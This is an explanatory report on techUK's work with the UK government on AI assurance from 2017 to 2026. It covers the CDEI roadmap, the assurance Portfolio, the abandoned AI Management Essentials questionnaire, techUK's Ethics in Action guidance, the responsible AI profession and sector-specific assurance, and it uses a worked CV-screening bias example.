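# techUK's work on AI assurance and responsible AI adoption

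## What AI assurance is, and techUK's first work on it with government, 2017–2023

techUK is the main trade association of the UK technology industry. Since 2021 it has worked with the UK government on AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The term comes from accountancy, where an independent auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors need not take the company's word for them. Ministers hoped that firms would buy and sell similar checks on AI, and that this market would complement regulation.

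techUK grew out of an older trade body called Intellect. Antony Walker, its deputy chief executive, led the change, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The relaunch came in November 2013, when the association had more than 800 member companies, as Computer Weekly reported. On its *About us* page techUK counts over 1,000 members, more than 600 of them small or medium-sized, and by October 2026 techUK put the total at over 1,100. It has no power to make or enforce rules. Its influence comes from answering government consultations, publishing guidance and bringing officials and companies into the same room.

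techUK's members do not all want the same thing from AI assurance. The committee that has steered its AI work since August 2024 reflects this range. techUK lists people from Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, which build AI or the hardware for it, from the drug company GSK, which uses it, and from EY and BSI Group, which sell audits or certification. A rule that forced firms to hire outside auditors would bring EY work but cost a small software company money, and techUK represents both kinds of firm.

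techUK has held a Digital Ethics Summit every year since 2017. It also runs a members-only Digital Ethics Working Group, which responds to consultations and collects examples of good practice, and which later supplied cases for a techUK paper, *Ethics in Action*. *Digital Ethics Summit 2021* looked back on the first five summits and described a shift from discussing principles to discussing how to put them into practice. Assurance was the main proposal for doing so. techUK still treats it as an open question whether assurance is the answer to building trust, and put that question on the programme of its tenth summit, *Digital Ethics Summit 2026*.

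### Three checks on one hiring tool

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the government body that began the UK's work on AI assurance. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), it described two problems that a buyer of AI faces: getting reliable evidence about whether the system deserves trust, and getting that evidence in a usable form. In the longer edition of the roadmap, the CDEI borrowed the structure of a solution from accountancy, where an assurance job has three parties (the one responsible for the thing being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject, criteria to judge it by, enough good evidence, and a conclusion.

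For example, a supplier might sell an employer a tool that screens CVs. If the tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 21% from another, the second group's selection rate is 0.70 times the first's. Here, the supplier is the responsible party and the employer is the user. What the employer learns about the tool depends heavily on which check it pays for.

A bias audit examines what goes into the tool and what comes out. The auditor would use the records to calculate the two rates and report their ratio. How much the ratio means depends on the number of applicants. With 100 in each group, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 in each, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The result also depends on the measure chosen. The same tool rejects 70% of the first group and 79% of the second, which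 gives a ratio of 0.89, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that milder figure. The CDEI noted in 2021 that so many measures of bias were in use that buyers and auditors struggled to know what a given result measured. It wanted standards bodies to settle on a few measures and let the acceptable level depend on the context.

The audit would therefore establish the 0.70, but not what caused it, whether the law permits it, or whether next year's applicants would fare the same. Finding the cause requires access to the system. In an example from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), an outside auditor examines a recruitment tool and finds that it favours candidates from a certain area. Home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so a tool that has no data on those characteristics may still sort people by them.

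An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about who might gain or lose from a tool, usually completed before anyone uses it. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. For the CV tool, a careful assessor would probably notice that addresses can stand in for ethnicity, and would ask whether a rejected applicant can appeal to a person. The assessment would list risks and planned remedies. It could not include the 0.70 figure, because the tool would not yet have screened anybody, and its quality would depend on the judgement and candour of whoever completed it.

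A certificate is an independent body's statement that a product, service, organisation or person meets a set standard, so its value depends on that standard. If the supplier held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, the employer would know that the supplier has a working process for finding and handling risks. The employer still wouldn't know the tool's ratio, which could be 0.70 even if the supplier was well run. A certificate for the tool itself could cover the ratio only if a standard set an acceptable one, and the CDEI thought a universal standard for fairness very unlikely. It also warned that a certificate issued without an agreed standard could give buyers false confidence.

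The CDEI arranged the techniques along a spectrum. Impact assessment is at one end and suits matters that nobody can yet observe or measure. Formal verification is at the other end. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exact requirement, so it cannot guarantee anything as contested as fairness. Compliance audits and performance tests fall between them. Audits compare a firm's conduct with laws or its own policies, while performance tests compare a system's results with a numerical target. The CDEI pointed out that tests can show whether a system meets its specification, but not whether the specification was sensible. It noted that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. If the supplier had told its engineers to reproduce past recruiters' choices, the CV tool might pass every test and be unfair because it met that specification.

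### Five principles and no new regulator

The UK's approach to governing AI gave firms a reason to care about assurance. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set five principles for AI in every sector. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; be as transparent and explainable as their use requires; and treat people fairly. Somebody should be clearly accountable for overseeing them, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right, which the white paper calls contestability and redress. The government left existing regulators to interpret the principles in their own fields. It later explained in guidance that the principles set out what AI systems should achieve, while assurance techniques and technical standards help firms achieve it.

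This arrangement is awkward for the employer with the CV tool because recruitment has no regulator of its own. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. None of the white paper's five principles, including fairness, provides a number to compare with 0.70. The employer needs evidence that would satisfy either regulator, and someone has to decide what counts as evidence.

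### The 2021 roadmap

The CDEI had started on that question fifteen months before the white paper. Chris Philp, the technology minister, launched its roadmap on 8 December 2021 in a speech at techUK's fifth Digital Ethics Summit. The CDEI wanted the UK to have a thriving AI assurance industry within five years, with established professional services firms and start-ups independently checking whether AI systems do what their makers claim. It modelled this on the UK's cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 people full-time in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The forecast that AI assurance could be worth billions came from this comparison, not from an estimate of what AI firms would pay for.

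The roadmap had six priorities. The CDEI addressed some of them mainly to regulators or standards bodies, but each left industry something to do.

| Priority | The CDEI's view of the position in 2021 | What it wanted from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and concentrated on topics that threaten reputations | Learn the risks of the AI they build or buy, settle who answers for each, and ask suppliers for evidence |
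| Market | Young, fragmented and mostly serving developers | Help government and regulators fill skills gaps and strengthen incentives; use outside checkers where in-house expertise runs out |
| Standards | A crowd of projects, often of little use to someone checking a system | Help standards bodies agree common ways to measure risk and to manage AI |
| Profession | No clear route to qualification | Work with professional and accreditation bodies to build one |
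| Regulation | Promising efforts by a few regulators, such as the ICO | Prepare to show compliance as regulators turn their concerns into checkable guidelines |
| Independent research | Weak links between companies and researchers | Give outside researchers room, and access to systems, to look for risks |

The hardest problem falls under the first two priorities, and the CDEI openly acknowledged it in the longer edition. Firms were buying checks on whatever might embarrass them, which created a risk of "ethics washing", where a company commissions only the assurance that makes it look good. The employer in the example could order an audit for bias between men and women and publish a good result without ever checking for bias by ethnicity. More demand of this sort would make the market bigger without making AI more trustworthy. The CDEI's answer was to define what firms must check across the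 whole range of risks and hold them to it.

On the day of the launch, techUK's *Agenda* for the summit included a panel on whether the tech industry could provide assurance independently, and who would make a trustworthy auditor. The CDEI thought self-checking would often be inadequate, because a buyer cannot know whether a supplier with a product to sell has reported faithfully. It also saw problems with relying on outside auditors. Companies might refuse them access to models and data for fear of losing trade secrets, and without an agreed standard, auditors were basing their advice heavily on their own judgement.

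Outside bodies that certify or audit AI systems also need checking, and accreditation does this by formally recognising that they are competent. The CDEI proposed to explore accreditation with the UK Accreditation Service and with professional bodies for computing and accountancy. It acknowledged that even a mature assurance system could fail. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures in official tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. The rating agencies are the more worrying precedent for AI, since they were independent third parties working in a long-established market.

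techUK backed the plan with a condition attached. In the CDEI's press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, Walker welcomed the ambition and added that checks must be "genuinely pro-innovation, proportionate and well aligned with existing standards and regulation". This is what one would expect from an association whose members include both sellers and buyers of audits. "Proportionate" can mean light checks for a film recommender and heavy ones for a CV screener, which the CDEI also wanted. It can also mean fewer checks. Walker's statement leaves room for both readings.

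### Asking industry what stood in the way

The CDEI spent the following year finding out why firms were not doing more, and techUK gave it access to companies. In July 2022 techUK hosted a symposium with the CDEI, in its London office and online. Members presented the techniques they were using and discussed technical standards and the differences between sectors, on the understanding that their views would inform policy and practical guidance. In October, speakers from NCC Group, Dataiku, Huawei and Rolls-Royce explained their methods in a techUK webinar, *AI Assurance in Action* (2022). Rolls-Royce presented Aletheia, its framework for assuring AI ethics, which other organisations had also adopted.

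The CDEI published the results of the year's work in December 2022 in its *Industry temperature check* (2022). The report drew on two ministerial roundtables (one with AI developers and one with assurance providers), the symposium, a series of interviews, and an online survey aimed at the recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicle sectors. The CDEI explained in a blog post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), that it chose these sectors for their different dangers: discrimination in recruitment, cyberattack and fraud in finance, and loss of life on the roads.

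The survey had 41 respondents across three sectors. An even split would put fewer than 14 in each, and the CDEI acknowledged that its recruitment sample was smaller than the others. Respondents picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and the CDEI converted their answers into ratings of high, medium and low without explaining how. The ratings are sometimes inconsistent. Poor awareness of standards is a medium barrier for vehicles in the summary of all three sectors but a high one in the vehicle chapter. The text on recruitment includes regulatory uncertainty among the key barriers, but the recruitment table leaves it blank. The report is useful as a list of complaints from people already interested in assurance, but it cannot show how common each complaint is among British firms.

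Participants in all three sectors rated lack of knowledge and skills as a serious problem. Recruitment firms often bought their tools and assumed that the supplier had checked them, and many participants did not know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves. Finance had an experienced regulator and a long history of auditing, but participants were unsure how to extend existing procedures to AI. Respondents in the vehicle sector complained that relevant standards did not exist, although a public database already listed more than 175. They also wanted a way to prove their efforts to customers, such as a certificate or a quality mark.

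Across the sectors, senior managers often did not know what responsible AI meant and so did not pay for it. Small companies found formal standards expensive and laborious. Assurance providers each used their own metrics, so buyers could not compare them. Many participants preferred external checks to internal ones because they were more impartial, but doubted the quality of those available and wanted a scheme to certify or accredit providers.

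The findings suggest that firms were waiting to learn what the law would require. Participants named compliance with present and future regulation as a key reason to pay for assurance, but they hesitated to spend on techniques that later rules might make irrelevant. Lack of demand was rated high in recruitment and vehicles, and medium in finance.

Most of the remedies provided information: an online hub for AI standards, a training module, recruitment guidance that the CDEI had written with the industry's trade body, and a collection of real examples. Participants had asked for much of this. Small firms wanted a free library of tools, and others wanted plain definitions of words like "fairness" and a clear explanation of which techniques would help with which regulations. Information is a reasonable response to a lack of knowledge but a weaker one to a lack of demand. To address demand, the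 CDEI listed the guide to assurance that it had published a year earlier. For regulatory uncertainty, it pointed to the coming white paper, which set principles and left the details to regulators.

### The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques

The collection of examples became the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that the government had promised it in the white paper as a collaboration with industry. techUK and the CDEI gathered the first cases with an online questionnaire, *AI Assurance case studies*. A company named its sector, described its technique in up to 200 words, said at what stage of the system's life it applied, and picked the government principles it was most relevant to. Further questions covered the main benefits and limitations. techUK passed the answers to the CDEI, which sifted and quality-assured them for relevance to assurance, trustworthiness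 and the principles.

techUK hosted the Portfolio's launch at its offices on 7 June 2023 and had Nvidia, Trilateral Research and Logically present case studies. By then the CDEI was part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The CDEI's launch announcement, *From principles to practice* (2023), described technical, procedural and educational approaches from several sectors but gave no number of cases. The CDEI had matched each technique to the white paper's five principles, and visitors could filter the collection by principle. An employer worried about the CV tool could pick "fairness" and see what other organisations had tried. This addressed a complaint from the year before that firms willing to check their systems often did not know which techniques existed.

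The CDEI stated that including a technique in the Portfolio did not mean the government endorsed it or the organisation behind it, because the aim was to show the range of options available. The disclaimer was needed because some contributors sell AI or assurance services, and a listing on a government website would be good advertising. In its call for submissions, the CDEI had described them as an opportunity for leading companies to "showcase" their methods. To endorse a technique, officials would have had to test it, or at least compare it with a standard, but they received only the company's own account.

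At the launch event, speakers returned to the question of who certifies the certifiers. According to techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023), they drew a parallel with accountancy and worried about the burden on business. The government took up the question again two years later in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. After the first edition of the Portfolio, the CDEI invited submissions from organisations in all sectors. By January 2025, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* page (2025) described the collection as developed "initially in collaboration with techUK".

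A collection like this can show that a technique exists and that at least one organisation says it has used it on a real system. That is useful to a manager who has never seen a bias audit, and an honest paragraph on limitations may be more useful than the description of the method. The collection cannot show how widely firms use a technique, because companies chose whether to take part, and one whose audit went badly had little reason to volunteer. It also cannot show that a technique works. If the supplier of the CV tool had submitted a case, readers would have learned how it carried out its audit. But the questionnaire did not ask for the selection ratio before and after the audit, the number of applicants behind each figure, or a second auditor's result on the same tool. Readers would need the first two, and ideally the third, to judge whether the audit did any good.

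## Guidance for member firms, 2024 to April 2025

In February 2024 the CDEI, newly renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), published its *Introduction to AI assurance*. Tess Buckley, who runs techUK's work on digital ethics, summarised it for members the same month. Buckley (2024) explained in *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) Launches Introduction to AI Assurance* that the guide treats measuring, evaluating and communicating as separate steps. With the CV tool, calculating the ratio of 0.70 is measurement, deciding whether 0.70 is acceptable is evaluation, and telling the employer is communication. The guide also suggested five actions for firms: check which existing laws apply, train staff, review internal governance, watch for guidance from sector regulators, and help write standards.

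A small company could follow all five and still not know whether it was doing enough. The RTA's next project was meant to help companies judge this, and techUK found people to test the draft.

### The self-assessment tool that DSIT dropped

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) was a questionnaire for firms to check their own handling of AI. It had ten sections of multiple-choice questions. Three covered internal processes (a record of the firm's AI systems, an AI policy, fairness), five covered risk (impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection), and two covered communication (reporting problems, informing outsiders). DSIT distilled the questions from the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, the EU AI Act, and a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST. Completing the questionnaire would not earn a firm a certificate or prove that it complied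 with any of the three. DSIT intended to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but the public draft contained only the questions.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the questionnaire covered a firm's processes, not its AI products. The fairness section asked whether a firm had a clear definition of fairness for its systems, a way to detect unfair outcomes and a process for monitoring them. The employer with the CV tool could tick "Yes, for all" to each question without knowing the tool's ratio.

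The bias section had a more specific flaw. Firms that buy AI had to say whether they held records of all the data used to train it. Those without records were told to skip the next question, which was about checks on that data, such as requesting the developer's bias audit. An employer that knew nothing about how its CV tool was trained would therefore miss the question it most needed to see.

techUK hosted a half-day workshop on the draft on 11 September 2024. According to Buckley (2024), in *TechUK Hosts Workshop with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, some members were impressed that officials had condensed the leading frameworks into short prompts. Others asked how to interpret the questions and who in a company should answer them. They wanted clearer lines of accountability and an explanation of where each question came from, and they discussed how the position of a firm that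 develops AI differs from that of one that deploys it.

DSIT later counted this workshop as one of three held after three pilots with industry, and described it as testing with small and medium-sized firms "via techUK". techUK's *Workshop for SMEs with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA)* (2024) advertised the event to small firms and start-ups. But Buckley described the attendees as members of the Digital Ethics Working Group, and did not say how many came from small companies. Members of a digital ethics working group probably find such a questionnaire easier than the average small employer would.

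The public consultation opened on 6 November 2024. In techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024), Sue Daley, its director of technology and innovation, welcomed the government's approach, and techUK invited members to discuss a formal response. DSIT had received 65 responses when the consultation closed in January 2025. The department was still revising the tool that summer, when techUK advertised a second workshop to review the feedback and test changes.

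DSIT then abandoned the AI Management Essentials tool. It published the government's response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, in February 2026, fifteen months after the consultation opened. Most respondents liked the tool, but many thought one set of questions could not suit firms of every size and role, and some found the language too technical. Companies using bought-in AI often could not see the supplier's data or internal processes, so they could not answer questions about them. DSIT concluded that the scope was too broad and planned narrower guidance for small firms that deploy AI. Members had raised the problem of the different roles of developers and deployers at techUK's workshop before the consultation began.

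When DSIT ruled out the tool, it also ruled out the one proposal that might have created demand, which was to make the questionnaire compulsory for companies selling AI to the government. An "overwhelming majority" of respondents had thought this would be a strong incentive, although most also saw a risk to competition because small suppliers would struggle with the paperwork. Some pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers, since suppliers would be assessing themselves.

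techUK has continued to act as a go-between. At a workshop in March 2026, its members tested the government's early ideas on how employers should tell staff about AI at work. techUK reported a familiar concern from the room, that complicated procedures would deter adoption and weigh most on small businesses.

### *Ethics in Action*

techUK published its own guidance, *Ethics in Action*, in the month the consultation opened. The paper takes the white paper's five principles in turn. For each one, techUK explains the principle, lists tools and usually standards that could help, and describes what one or two companies have done.

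| Principle | Some of the tools | Standards | Company cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to fool or break a system), formal verification, impact assessment | ISO/IEC 24029-2 on neural networks, 27001 on information security, 5259 on data quality, TR 5469 on functional safety | Kainos |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Model cards, system cards, methods for explaining a model's outputs | IEEE 7001 on transparency in autonomous systems | GreenhouseAI |
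| Fairness | Fairness metrics, bias detection, rebalancing of training data | ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias, TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns | Sopra Steria, Epic |
| Accountability and governance | Ethics boards, audits, detailed records | ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, 42001 on AI management, 25059 on software quality, TR 5469 | Trilateral Research, MeVitae |
| Contestability and redress | Human review, a separate complaints process, algorithmic recourse | None named | VE3 |

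Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they would have to change to get a different decision, such as how much debt a loan applicant would need to pay off.

The paper closes with a larger grid that sets 13 assurance mechanisms and 10 standards against the five principles. A "Yes" marks a strong, direct application, while a "No" means only that the tool is not a primary one for that principle. Nine of the 10 standards match a single principle. techUK recommended the grid to firms with little money, which could use it to look for tools that serve several principles. The labels are techUK's own judgements, and it invited readers to dispute them by email. The number of "Yes" marks measures how widely a tool applies, not how well it works, and techUK cautioned that some tools that serve one principle are still very important.

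The transparency case comes from GreenhouseAI, which supports a British financial services company holding data on more than 30 million adults. The company requires a "License to Operate" for its models. The licence is a form of model card, a short document giving a model's intended use, training data, performance and limits. It also covers the data the model receives in production, ethical considerations and caveats. Staff begin compiling it during development, once they judge the model viable for live use, and software gathers much of the information automatically. Staff update the licence when they retrain the model, and it stays with the model throughout its lifetime.

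Each intended use needs its own licence, even when one model derives from another. Suppose the company had a model that predicts missed payments and adapted it to choose which customers receive loan offers. The two models might be nearly identical, but their mistakes would have different consequences. Staff would have to write down the new purpose and its limits instead of relying on the old paperwork. The licence should also let a newcomer understand the model even if everyone who built it has left. techUK's account doesn't identify anyone who can refuse a licence, and if nobody can, the licence is a good record but its name is misleading.

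VE3, a technology firm, described a process it set up with a global financial services provider to remedy wrong decisions by an AI system. For important decisions such as loan approvals, a person reviews the system's output before it becomes final. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can challenge it through an online portal. When the system wrongly classed several applicants as high-risk, they used the portal to supply more context, which triggered a review of how the system had reached its decision.

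This procedure is plausible, and the incident suggests that people used it. But applicants must have learned of their classification before they could contest it, and techUK doesn't explain how they did, or why human review hadn't caught the errors first. The case would be much stronger with the number of challenges, the share that succeeded and the time each took. techUK reports that the portal and related measures "significantly improved" the provider's governance, but gives no measurement.

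Sopra Steria's case is more persuasive because it includes a specific change that resulted from an ethics review. The consultancy was working with a start-up on AI to shorten MRI scans for cancer detection. Its ethics team found that the project had already dealt with common concerns such as job losses, but that the developers had not considered ethnic bias because MRI scans show internal organs. There was no evidence of such bias in MRI at the time, but the team agreed to monitor the gender, age and ethnicity of trial participants. Later that year, medical journals reported ethnic and gender bias in some MRI datasets and the AI systems built from them.

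The review changed what the trial recorded, which matters because researchers may find it hard to establish participants' ethnicity after a trial ends. To show that the system works equally well for everyone, the team would also need enough patients in each group to compare error rates. techUK reports neither the group sizes nor the error rates.

The remaining cases also describe procedures. Kainos ran workshops on ethics and harm for defence AI projects, repeated them as the projects developed, and used the results to plan tests. Epic, which sells patient record systems to hospitals, built software that tracks how AI models perform on each hospital's patients, broken down by age, sex and ethnicity. Trilateral Research makes a tool for protecting children from exploitation. Its licensing contract requires the company to look for bias in the data and the client to check for bias in how its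 staff use the tool.

MeVitae, which makes recruitment technology, is the closest match to the CV tool. techUK lists the company's bias audits, its voluntary participation in an ICO audit, and its ISO 27001 certificate. ISO 27001 covers information security, so the certificate isn't evidence of fair hiring. The bias audits could be evidence of it, but techUK doesn't give their results.

None of the seven cases includes an error rate, a selection ratio or a count of complaints upheld. The companies supplied the cases through techUK's working group, and several described products or services they sell. *Ethics in Action* therefore has the same weakness as the Portfolio. Its cases can give a manager ideas, but they don't support techUK's statement that they "demonstrate successful achievement of each principle". techUK again relied on examples from member companies in an October 2025 follow-up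 on immersive technology.

### When measures of fairness conflict

techUK was franker about fairness metrics. It noted that more than 20 exist and that they can be "in tension with each other". It named three. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds a further condition, that unqualified people also have the same chance across groups.

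Suppose 100 people from each group apply through the CV tool, and 30 in the first group and 21 in the second are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would select exactly those 51 people. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds, but its selection rates would be 30% and 21%, the same ratio of 0.70 as before. To achieve demographic parity, the employer could select nine unqualified people from the second group. Unqualified applicants in that group would then have a 9 in 79 chance of selection, against zero in the first group, which breaks equalised odds. The employer could instead reject nine qualified people from the first group, which breaks both equalised odds and equal opportunity.

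If the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, even a perfect tool fails one of these tests. The employer also has to trust the label "qualified", which may come from past recruiters' biased decisions. techUK advised that different metrics suit different contexts but didn't explain how to choose between them, so a supplier could still pick the one that made its tool look best.

Other advice in the paper is too timid. Where AI contributes to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, techUK suggested that operators "might consider being prepared to offer an appropriate explanation". UK data protection law already gave people rights to information and human review when such decisions were fully automated, subject to some exceptions. A small firm could conclude from the paper that respecting these rights was optional.

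The foreword also gets two dates wrong. It refers to the government's "2024 AI White Paper", although techUK's reference list correctly gives 2023. It also states that the EU AI Act would enter into force on 2 February 2025. The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions began to apply in February. The second error is more serious because a member selling into Europe might have thought the Act was not yet law.

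### Who does the work

At the 2024 workshop, members asked who in a company should answer the government's questions. techUK returned to this in April 2025 with *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession*, a paper on responsible AI practitioners, who put ethical and safety principles into practice inside an organisation. The paper identifies three gaps that hold them back.

Companies disagree about where responsible AI practitioners should sit in the organisation, how much authority they should have and how they should work with developers. Larger companies tend to create specialised posts, while smaller ones add the duties to existing jobs. techUK cites a report by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which found that 69% of data protection professionals had taken on oversight of AI.

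Practitioners also have no established career path. They come from philosophy, law, computer science, compliance and the social sciences, and many created their own positions after noticing a problem that nobody was handling. techUK compares the field to privacy work twenty years earlier. It considers the mix of backgrounds a strength but says it makes hiring difficult.

Training is the remaining gap. techUK lists six postgraduate degrees and nine short courses, ranging from a six-hour online programme to a 22-month degree at Cambridge. It doesn't endorse or verify any of them, so an employer comparing candidates' certificates can learn from the list how long each course takes but not which one produces competent people.

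techUK doesn't expect one person to master every relevant subject. It describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which the practitioner coordinates a network of experts across the organisation. For the CV tool, the practitioner might ask a data scientist for the selection rates, a lawyer how the Equality Act applies, and the head of recruitment how rejected candidates can appeal. The practitioner's skill lies in knowing whom to ask and getting them to agree on what to do.

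The model could make the coordinator a convenient person to blame. techUK warns companies against creating these posts to deflect responsibility, and wants leaders, developers and operational teams to share accountability. This is sensible, since a coordinator who cannot stop a launch shouldn't answer for it alone. But shared accountability can leave nobody accountable, and techUK doesn't specify who should answer for what. A company would still need to name the person who decides whether to use the CV tool, probably the head of recruitment, and record what the practitioner advised.

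### Whether to certify practitioners

One argument for certification is that employers currently have no reliable way to tell experts from people who only have a new job title. A recognised qualification would give employers a benchmark for hiring and training providers a standard to teach to. techUK thinks it could also reassure regulators and the public, and make colleagues more willing to act on a practitioner's advice. Clearer boundaries might keep practitioners from having to handle every problem connected with AI, which techUK links to burnout. techUK points to financial services, where skilled risk and compliance staff helped build the UK's international reputation.

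However, a rigid qualification could exclude the philosophers and social scientists whom techUK values. Fees would be hardest on people with less money, and existing practitioners might have to pay to prove their competence. techUK also fears that ethical judgement would be reduced to a compliance checklist, and that AI would change faster than the syllabus. There is also no obvious body to run the scheme. Commercial certifiers may put profit first, universities may charge too much, and industry associations, including techUK itself, may lack a broad view of society.

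techUK explains that established professions restrict entry through demanding qualifications, which lets members charge more and recover the cost of their training. Cheaper certification would admit more people but might weaken the incentive to keep standards high. The paper proposes flexible certification that recognises several routes, including experience.

The value of certification depends largely on whether examiners can recognise good work. techUK reports that practitioners find success hard to define and measure. If so, a certificate may show that its holder knows the main laws and standards, but not that the holder makes AI systems safer or fairer. That knowledge is still useful and might justify a modest entry qualification. Excluding uncertified people would require evidence that certified practitioners do better work, and techUK presents none.

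techUK's recommendations follow from the gaps. It wants organisations to give practitioners a clear mandate, enough authority to influence development and a direct line to senior leaders. Professional bodies should involve current practitioners in designing certification, and should separate the work of ethics, audit and compliance. Policymakers should fund education, monitor the profession and support collaboration "through networks like techUK". That last request would benefit techUK itself. None of the recommendations has a cost or a deadline.

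The evidence for these claims is thin. In the paper, techUK refers to existing literature and "discussions with current practitioners", but doesn't report how many people it spoke to, how it chose them or what it asked. In *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Buckley (2025) adds that the Digital Ethics Working Group has about 40 members and that the approach was "conversational, mixed-methods". She wanted the paper to be by and for practitioners, who know the work well but stand to gain if companies give them more authority.

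This particularly affects the advice on reporting lines. techUK states that practitioners with direct access to senior leaders report great success in putting ethical frameworks into practice. Without a sample, readers cannot tell how many practitioners said so, or how those without such access fared. Companies that take ethics seriously may also be more likely to grant access and to act on advice, in which case giving a practitioner direct access to senior leaders would achieve less than the paper implies. The three gaps are a believable description of what practitioners experience, and techUK was still citing them in June 2026, when it took on the industry advisory group of the AI Assurance Consortium.

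## Assurance by sector, and the adoption of bought and agentic AI, 2025–2026

*Ethics in Action* gave firms in every industry the same advice. In June 2025 techUK held five events to find out how organisations apply such advice in justice and emergency services, financial services, education, health and social care, and defence. It published the resulting paper, *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem*, in December 2025.

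techUK turned to sectors because organisations face different dangers, answer to different regulators and have different amounts of money and skill. They therefore rank ethical principles differently and apply them in different ways. techUK also pointed out that people who use public services often have no alternative provider. A customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a defendant cannot pick another court.

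All five sectors have strict regulation and little tolerance for risk, and techUK hoped these similarities would help them learn from one another. Recruitment is not one of the five, so the employer with the CV tool would have to borrow assurance practices from those sectors.

| Sector | Main risk | Existing rules and guidance | Capacity to check AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and emergency services | Errors affecting people's liberty or safety, often involving sensitive data | Policing's AI covenant, ICO guidance, general standards; oversight is fragmented | Cautious but growing use; less money for pilots than health or defence | Police facial recognition |
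| Financial services | Unfair or unreliable models | Long-standing rules on managing models; duties to clients | Comparatively advanced | AI testing by Virgin Money and PwC |
| Education | Harm to children's development or safety; wider inequality | Emerging guidance from the Department for Education and practitioners | Schools often cannot judge suppliers' claims | None named |
| Health and social care | Clinical harm, which can build up over a patient's care | Clinical safety standards, data protection law | Varies between NHS trusts | None named |
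| Defence | Loss of life or compromised intelligence, with adversaries trying to cause failures | International humanitarian law | More money for pilots; specialised testing | None named |

Finance has an advantage in AI assurance because banks have practised model risk management since before AI. Under this practice, people who did not build a model test it before use and keep checking it afterwards. A bank can add a fairness test to that routine, whereas a school would have to create the routine and find someone to run it. For education, techUK recommended simpler frameworks and investment in schools' capacity to use them.

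Capacity also varies within sectors. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and Imperial College London used interviews and focus groups to study defence, national security and policing. According to *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a techUK guest post on the study, they found both early adopters and organisations that had barely started. A single chapter of guidance for "defence" would therefore have readers at very different stages. They also found that buyers were confused about what assurance firms offered, and that those firms struggled to get the information they needed.

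### Common frameworks and sector versions

techUK made three recommendations. It wanted organisations to consolidate frameworks by building on established practices instead of inventing more. It wanted sectors to adapt principles and guidelines to their own obligations and skills, and to share lessons through formal channels and joint pilots.

Consolidation and adaptation do not always conflict. If face recognition software makes one false match for every 1,000 faces, a police force that scans 10,000 people in a crowd would wrongly flag about ten of them. A clinic that scans 50 patients a day to find their records would get about one false match every 20 days, but that patient might receive someone else's medicine. The police and the clinic could measure false matches in the same way, report them for the same ethnic groups and still set different limits. The CDEI had proposed this combination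 of common measurement and separate limits in 2021.

The conflict arises if each sector also adapts the measurement. The supplier would then have to test the same software twice, and neither buyer could use the other's results. In its executive summary, techUK doesn't say which parts of a framework should stay common, or which frameworks organisations should stop using. Naming frameworks to drop would be awkward for techUK, because members such as BSI sell certification against particular standards.

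Sharing lessons could help schools most, provided they receive test results as well as advice. A school without a data scientist cannot set up a testing team like a bank's, but it could use another school's results for the same product if the supplier allowed their release and the pupils were similar enough.

techUK describes the paper as qualitative research from its events. The health event shows who took part. techUK listed speakers from IBM, KPMG, BSI, the engineering firm Synoptix and DSIT. The BSI speaker was responsible for new AI assessment services, and the one from Synoptix was developing its assurance offering. The KPMG speaker had also chaired an NHS audit committee for eight years, so the panel had experience of buying as well as selling. But techUK had announced beforehand that the paper would highlight how its members were "embedding ethics in their practices".

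Discussions like these can show that a technique is in use and that practitioners keep running into certain obstacles. They are also good evidence that hospitals need tests that banks don't, but are weaker evidence for ranking sectors by maturity, because an invited bank may be far ahead of the average bank. Like the cases in the Portfolio, they cannot show that assurance prevented harm.

### Five barriers to adoption

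techUK also promotes the adoption of AI, and assurance is only part of that work. Its AI Adoption Working Group contributed to techUK's *AI Adoption in the UK* (2023), a report published in the same month as the government's white paper. The report names five barriers: poor or inaccessible data, lack of trust, organisational culture, too little computing power, and a shortage of skills. Assurance bears most directly on trust. It can reveal bad data or untrained staff, but somebody still has to fix the data and train the staff, and no audit will supply computing power.

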